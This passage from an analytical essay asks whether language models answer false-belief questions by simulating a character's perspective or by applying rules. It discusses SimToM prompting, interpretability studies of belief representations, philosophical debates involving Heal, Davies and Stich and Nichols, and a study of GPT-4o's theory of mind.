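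This result is the most direct challenge to simulation in this group of studies, but it doesn't rule simulation out. A simulator also has to keep an outdated view separate from the facts, and the shared heads might do only that. To rule out perspective-taking, a study would have to show that belief questions require nothing beyond what photograph questions require. The result also comes from a single model.

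Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found something similar with a wider range of sentences. They gave models sentences in which a cup is one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, a film, the past, a hypothetical situation or someone's belief. They identified a small part of the activations, which they call a router, that determines which colour the model outputs. A router fitted to one kind of sentence also controlled the output for the others, including sentences about belief.

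The study used models with about 3 billion parameters and sentences that state each belief outright. In the same team's paper on belief and reality, models of that size couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen, although models with about 7 billion parameters could. The shared router may therefore explain how a model reports a stated belief, but not how it infers one.

That paper does test inference in the larger models. In its stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. When the story stated a person's belief directly, adding a sentence about what that person saw hardly ever changed the model's answer. Yet inferred and stated beliefs largely shared the same part of the activations, which suggests that the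 model first works out Carol's belief and then stores it much as it stores a belief it has read.

### What each account predicts

Simulation, rule use and general state-tracking lead to different expectations about what happens inside a model, though some of them overlap.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The answer about Noor depends on a state like the one produced by the filtered story about "you" | Aoki and Kawahara found a small effect that a shared answer could explain |
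| Simulation | Disabling what the model uses to draw conclusions from "your" evidence also disrupts its answers about Noor | Not tested in these studies |
| Rule use | Changing a record of who saw what changes the answer | Prakash and colleagues confirmed this, with the rules in the prompt |
| Rule use, with rules only about minds | Belief questions depend on parts that photograph questions don't use | Sahin found shared heads, which counts against this unless other parts serve only beliefs |
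| General state-tracking | Beliefs, photographs, paintings and past states depend on the same parts | Sahin and Steele and colleagues found shared parts in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters |

The experiments on visibility can't separate rule use from simulation, because a simulator and a rule-user would reach the same answer from the same record of who saw what. Someone who simulates Noor must also know what she saw to know which situation to imagine. A rule-user differs in how they take the next step, from "she didn't see the swap" to "she still thinks it's oat milk".

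Evidence about quarantine doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. Steele and colleagues removed the part of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's activations that selects a character's belief. The model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, and its answers shifted towards reality. Removing the matching part for reality had the reverse effect, shifting answers about the facts towards the character's belief. A simulation theorist could call the first result a failure of quarantine, but the two results together suggest that the model selects between two records instead of protecting one from the other.

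Simulation theory's most distinctive prediction is process reuse, which is hard to test in a language model. Every prompt passes through the same layers, so the processing of questions about "you" and questions about Noor will always overlap somewhat. To support simulation theory, the overlap would have to be in the parts that draw conclusions from evidence, not just in those that recognise words or choose an answer letter.

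Researchers could test this with stories in which a character has to draw a conclusion. Suppose Noor tastes almond in the foam. Researchers could look for an intervention that stops a model from concluding "this is almond milk" when the story is about "you", and then apply it to the story about Noor. If the model simulates her, it should also stop attributing that conclusion to her. If it relies on a separate rule about how people respond to evidence, its answer about Noor could stay the same. A photograph of the pitcher provides a control, since it can go out of date but can't draw a conclusion.

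## Whether filtering a story counts as simulation

The prompting procedure might count as simulation regardless of what happens inside the model. SimToM has one stage for taking Sally's perspective and another for answering from it, and simulation theorists describe people in much the same way. Whether this similarity is more than superficial depends on what simulation requires, which philosophers disagree about.

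### The case for calling it simulation

Despite the name of their method, Wilf and colleagues take no side between simulation theory and theory-theory as accounts of how people understand other minds. They say only that they built a simulation-based method as well as they could. They cite Heal to argue that a language model could simulate at all. As they read her, it doesn't matter how a mechanism works as long as it produces similar mental states, so an artificial one might do as well as a brain.

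The paper they cite, Heal's *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994), defends a narrower view. Heal claims that anyone who thinks about another person's thoughts must use the same ability they would use to think about the subject matter of those thoughts, plus something extra. She refuses to define simulation by its mechanism, but she doesn't think similar results are enough to count as simulation either. She presents this as a claim about what ordinary people do in ordinary life, and she doesn't discuss machines.

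Her version still fits SimToM quite well. In the second call, the model predicts where Sally will look by working out where the ball is, using the same ability it uses to follow any other story. The idea has a precedent in older AI research on simulative reasoning, in which a program predicts another agent's conclusions by applying its own rules of inference to that agent's premises. Barnden, in *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, considers this technique strongly related to simulation theory.

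### Deletion in place of quarantine

Someone who simulates Sally has to set aside what they know about the ball, but the prompt for SimToM's second call leaves that information out, so the model has nothing to set aside. The call is like phoning a friend who has heard only the first half of the story and asking him where the ball is. He will say "in the basket" because he believes it, without pretending anything.

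A defender can reply that quarantine can be done in more than one way. Someone had to choose a friend who knew exactly as much as Sally, and the first call in SimToM does the equivalent when it takes the whole story and separates what Sally knows from what she doesn't. I think this reply works for the two calls together, but it doesn't make the second call a simulation.

Quarantine is also selective in people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who imagines that Rome is in France can combine this pretence with the genuine belief that people in France speak French, and infer within the pretence that Romans speak French. A simulator therefore has to keep out the beliefs that the other person lacks and let in the rest. SimToM's filter does this only for events in the story. If the story is about a medieval doctor who has never heard of germs, deleting sentences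 from it won't remove what the model learned about germs in training, so the model would have to quarantine that knowledge without the filter's help.

### The second call as ordinary reading

Another complaint is that the second call tests only whether a model can find an object's location in a short text. Gordon would hardly object, because his ascent routine also replaces a question about Sally's belief with a question about the world.

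On Heal's account, when I simulate Sally, I keep track of whose view I am considering. I start with a thought about what Sally believes and end with another, and imagining that the ball is in the basket is only part of thinking about her. The model doesn't do this in the second call, because it has no other view of the room to distinguish from Sally's. Her name is still in the question, but the difference between her view and the facts exists only in the first call and in the code that connects the two calls.

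The encyclopaedia's definition of simulation raises a different difficulty, because it counts a mechanism as reused only when the mechanism does something other than its primary job, as when the visual system produces a mental picture instead of helping someone see. A model that answers a question about a filtered story is doing what it does with every story, which looks like ordinary use. But it is doubtful that the distinction applies to language models, since developers first train them to predict text and they perform every later task by producing text. If that is their primary job, nothing they do could be reuse and no language model could ever simulate anything, which seems too easy a way to settle the matter.

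### Rules about perception

SimToM's ToMi prompt includes rules about who knows what. These resemble the rule about seeing, which theory-theorists think we all know tacitly. A model that applies such rules to work out what Sally knows makes the kind of deduction that theory-theory describes.

Simulation theorists can still allow a role for general knowledge. Heal grants that people need concepts such as perception and belief, and that they know some general truths about how these are connected. But she denies that we could use such truths to work out what a person with certain beliefs and desires will conclude or decide. In her view, we have to think the matter through ourselves. SimToM would then be a hybrid that uses a little theory to get started and simulation for the rest.

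But little is left to simulate once a story has been filtered. In Heal's examples, we already know what the other person thinks, and the hard part is seeing what follows. In ToMi, the hard part is working out who was in the room, and a correctly filtered false-belief story usually contains only one possible location. The control that added the rules to chain of thought also suggests that the rules account for much of SimToM's advantage over chain of thought. If SimToM is a hybrid on ToMi, it relies mostly on theory. On BigToM it involves hardly any theory or simulation, since the prompt just instructs the model to check whether the last sentence states that the character noticed the event.

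### Crediting the model or the whole procedure

SimToM divides the work between two calls to the model and the researchers' code and prompts. The whole procedure takes Sally's perspective in a reasonable sense, but that doesn't show that the model itself does.

Suppose an experimenter tells a three-year-old the Sally story but leaves out everything that happened while Sally was away. Asked where Sally will look, the child says "in the basket". This answer wouldn't show that the child understands false beliefs, because the experimenter did the part that three-year-olds find hard. GPT-3.5 was in the same position when it answered from stories that human annotators had filtered. In SimToM itself, the model filters the story, and it deserves credit for that. Wilf and colleagues conclude that models are surprisingly capable of perspective-taking when prompted, which is fair if perspective-taking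 means listing the events that a character knows about.

A model that can carry out two steps when a program arranges them may not arrange them itself when it answers a plain question about the whole story. Its success with the program therefore doesn't show that it simulates when answering unaided. Even if it answers correctly without help, it may have used a rule rather than simulation. Evidence that it simulates has to come from its unaided processing, which is why Aoki and Kawahara looked at activations.

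### What unaided failures show

A model that makes reality errors may still be simulating. Goldman's account predicts such errors whenever quarantine fails, and adults make them too. In an experiment that Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr published in 2003, a listener moved objects around a grid at the request of a "director" who couldn't see into some of the compartments. Listeners often reached for an object that they knew the director couldn't see and so couldn't mean.

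Psychologists disagree about what these errors show. Rubio-Fernández (2017) denies that the task reliably tests whether people use theory of mind when they communicate. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* goes further and calls the apparent failures successes. It compares scripted directors with unscripted ones and argues that the scripted requests were uncooperative, so listeners had good reason to misunderstand them. The curse of knowledge shows the same egocentric tendency, though, so the case for egocentric errors doesn't depend on this task.

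Without filtering, GPT-4 got almost all of ToMi's first-order false-belief questions wrong. A model that simulated Sally's perspective but always failed to quarantine its own knowledge would score like that, but so would one that ignored Sally. We can't distinguish these explanations just from the model answering with the object's real location.

Quarantine failures, in which the model's own knowledge leaks into a simulation, should also push answers only towards the facts. Yet at its highest effort setting, o3-mini usually gave the outdated answer to the reworded ToMi's true-belief questions, where leaked knowledge would have produced the right answer. The model may instead have misidentified who saw what, or it may answer every story of this type as if it contained a false belief.

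### The threat of collapse

Daniel Dennett questioned in 1987 whether simulating someone differs from applying a theory about them, as I have assumed so far. He argued that if I pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine depends on what I know about physics, and that pretending to be another person should be no different. Heal and Goldman replied that other people, unlike bridges, are similar to me, so I can use my own thinking to simulate theirs instead of consulting what I know about minds. Frank Jackson objected that I must then assume the similarity, which is itself a piece of theory. One answer to Jackson is that simulation only requires the similarity to exist, whether or not I have any belief about it.

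A language model differs from Sally in that it has never looked for a ball. When a prompt says "You are Sally", the model's response may depend on what it has learned about people from text, just as a person pretending to be a bridge relies on what they have learned about bridges. The model and Sally are more plausibly similar in how they draw conclusions, since both can infer "the ball is in the basket" from "the ball was in the basket and I saw nobody move it".

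Ravenscroft, in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, makes a similar distinction for people. He sees little risk of collapse when we simulate someone's reasoning about what is true, but a great risk when we simulate their decisions, if David Hume's followers are right that a decision combines a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. This account of decisions is almost identical to the theory-theorists' rule about action. A question about what Noor believes may therefore be a better candidate for simulation than a question about what she will do.

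Martin Davies's version of the worry is harder to escape. Davies (1994) raised it in the paper that Heal was answering, and Davies and Stone returned to it later in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*. It starts from a definition of tacit knowledge, on which someone tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its principles, a separate part of that person carries out the inferences from premises to conclusions that the principle describes. The evidence is which predictions change together. If one part changes, every prediction that depends on the matching principle should change, and the others should stay the same.

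Heal uses a deliberately absurd example to show how easily a simulator meets this condition. Suppose I could disconnect my heart, or carry a spare one, and use it to predict how other people's hearts behave. I subject it to the effort of climbing three flights of stairs, it speeds up to 120 beats a minute, and I predict the same for you. The heart's size and the resilience of its muscle each affect a group of my predictions, as separate principles in a theory of hearts would. If an illness weakened the muscle, all the predictions that depend on its resilience would change together. By Davies's definition, I would tacitly know a theory of hearts because I have a heart I can test. A mind that I can run off-line would give me a tacit theory of minds in the same way.

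Several replies are available:

- Davies suggests that there is no collapse if the simulator imagines that the ball is in the basket, instead of imagining "I believe that the ball is in the basket". The reasoning in between is then about balls and not about minds. Heal answers that the whole process still begins and ends with thoughts about what Sally believes, and that the links between those thoughts are what the definition is about.
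- Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols count something as a theory only if people store it outside the system that makes their own decisions. Heal points out that predicting you with my own mind would then be simulation, while predicting you with an identical spare mind would be theory. She doubts that anything important depends on this.
- Heal's own solution is to stop asking about mechanisms. If the ability to think about thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about their objects, then no definition of tacit knowledge can turn it into a separate ability. She also suspects that nobody could know a theory detailed enough to predict what follows from any given set of beliefs, since it would have to specify which background facts matter to every inference.

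The idea of a spare mind is less absurd for a language model, which can run in any number of copies. SimToM's second call is a new run of the same model on the filtered story, and I can't see a principled way to decide whether that run is the model's own reasoning or a spare mind's.

Collapse also affects how to read experiments on a model's internals. If researchers change one component and a whole group of answers about beliefs changes, this is evidence of a tacit theory by Davies's definition, even if the model is simulating. A more informative question is whether the model also uses that component to reason about the world. Stich and Nichols recommend this kind of question in *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, a reply to Heal. They call it pointless to ask which side wins and would rather find out which of the proposed processes people use.

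### Inheriting one's own mistakes

Mistaken predictions can help show whether someone is simulating. In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols base part of their argument against simulation on such mistakes. If people predict others by running their own decision-making system, their predictions should reproduce its quirks, including those nobody knows about. But shoppers choosing between identical items tend to take the one furthest to the right, and people don't expect this. That suggests people rely on an incomplete set of beliefs about how others choose.

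The example doesn't refute every form of simulation theory. Heal's theory covers only rational steps from one thought to another, and a preference for the right-hand side isn't such a step. Goldman could say that people who merely imagine the shop haven't given their decision-making system the right inputs.

A version for language models could start with a fact that the model gets wrong. Suppose it places the 25 de Abril Bridge in Porto, when the bridge is actually in Lisbon. In a story, Nina's friend is travelling around Portugal and sends her a photograph of himself on that bridge, and the question is which city Nina thinks he is in. If the model simulates Nina, it should attribute its own error to her and answer "Porto". In a second story, Nina has read that the bridge is in Lisbon. The model should now answer "Lisbon", and if it still answers "Porto", it has attributed its error to her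 despite what she read.

A model that used a theory would probably also answer "Porto" in the first story. It might apply the rule that people know where famous bridges are and look up the location in its own faulty memory. A better test would use problems on which the model and most people give different answers.

| The model's own answer | Most people's answer | Prediction for Nina if the model simulates | Prediction for Nina if it relies on knowledge about people |
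|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The right answer | The common wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | The model's own wrong answer | The right answer |

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. A model that answers "5 cents" and expects Nina to say "10 cents" isn't using its own reasoning in place of hers. The second row of the table is more useful, because there the simulating model has to attribute to Nina a mistake that people rarely make. Researchers would need to ask for the model's own answer in a separate conversation, so that it can't copy one answer from the other. They should also check that its predictions about Nina match its own mistakes more closely than another model's, since otherwise the problems might just be hard.

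None of the studies of filtering, unaided performance or internal mechanisms described above included this test. Researchers could run it with and without a perspective filter, and they wouldn't need access to a model's weights.

### Theory of mind as a causal model

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, set a more demanding standard than correct answers about Sally. In their view, having a theory of mind means having a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, though not necessarily the model humans have. It must combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence), work the same way in different situations (abstractness), and give matching results when predicting actions from mental states and when inferring mental states from actions (consistency).

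A simulator could pass all three tests, even though the definition sounds as if it excludes simulation. Someone who uses their own decision-making to predict what everyone else will do will predict systematically, whatever the situation. They can also work backwards from an action by imagining various beliefs and keeping those that would have led them to do the same thing. A failure on the tests therefore counts about equally against both accounts.

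In Muchovej and colleagues' first task, a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what Jason believes the containers hold, what they really hold and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o must predict which one he will open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations and compared GPT-4o's answers with those of simple rule-based programs. The closest match was the program that combined Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of reaching each container. The task is lenient, since "box" is the right answer 85% of the time. But GPT-4o's answers were less similar to those of a program that always says "box", and in some cases it correctly predicted that Jason would walk to the basket.

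The second task has the same structure but puts the character at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. GPT-4o still agreed most with the full program, but less closely than in the first task. Its predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately, at 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

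The two settings aren't quite equivalent. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but nobody can watch only the action in an action romance. A person who dislikes romance might sensibly wait 85 minutes for a pure action film, but the researchers score this as a mistake. This affects only 2 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, but the more distant option is correct in only 4 of the 27. A coherent reasoner who waited for the pure film would therefore have a correlation of about 0.78 between the two settings instead of 1. That is well above GPT-4o's 0.48, so the mismatch explains only part of the result.

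To test consistency, Muchovej and colleagues used GPT-4o's predictions of actions to calculate what it ought to infer when it works backwards. For a mental state m, an action a and the character's other mental states n, Bayes' rule gives

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m)

GPT-4o's inferences did not match these values well. The researchers also tried a more forgiving measure, counting an inference as consistent if it would lead GPT-4o to predict the action it was supposed to explain. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on this too. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but imperfect agreement doesn't establish that. They also report no human scores on these consistency tests, and people may not be perfectly consistent either.

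The study used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and measured the probability it assigned to each answer as the next piece of text, so the model could not reason before answering. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but did not test any. They also did not try a perspective filter, which could have removed the true contents of the containers from the prompt. The prompt already states what Jason believes, so even after filtering, the model would have had to weigh that belief against his tastes and the length of the walk.
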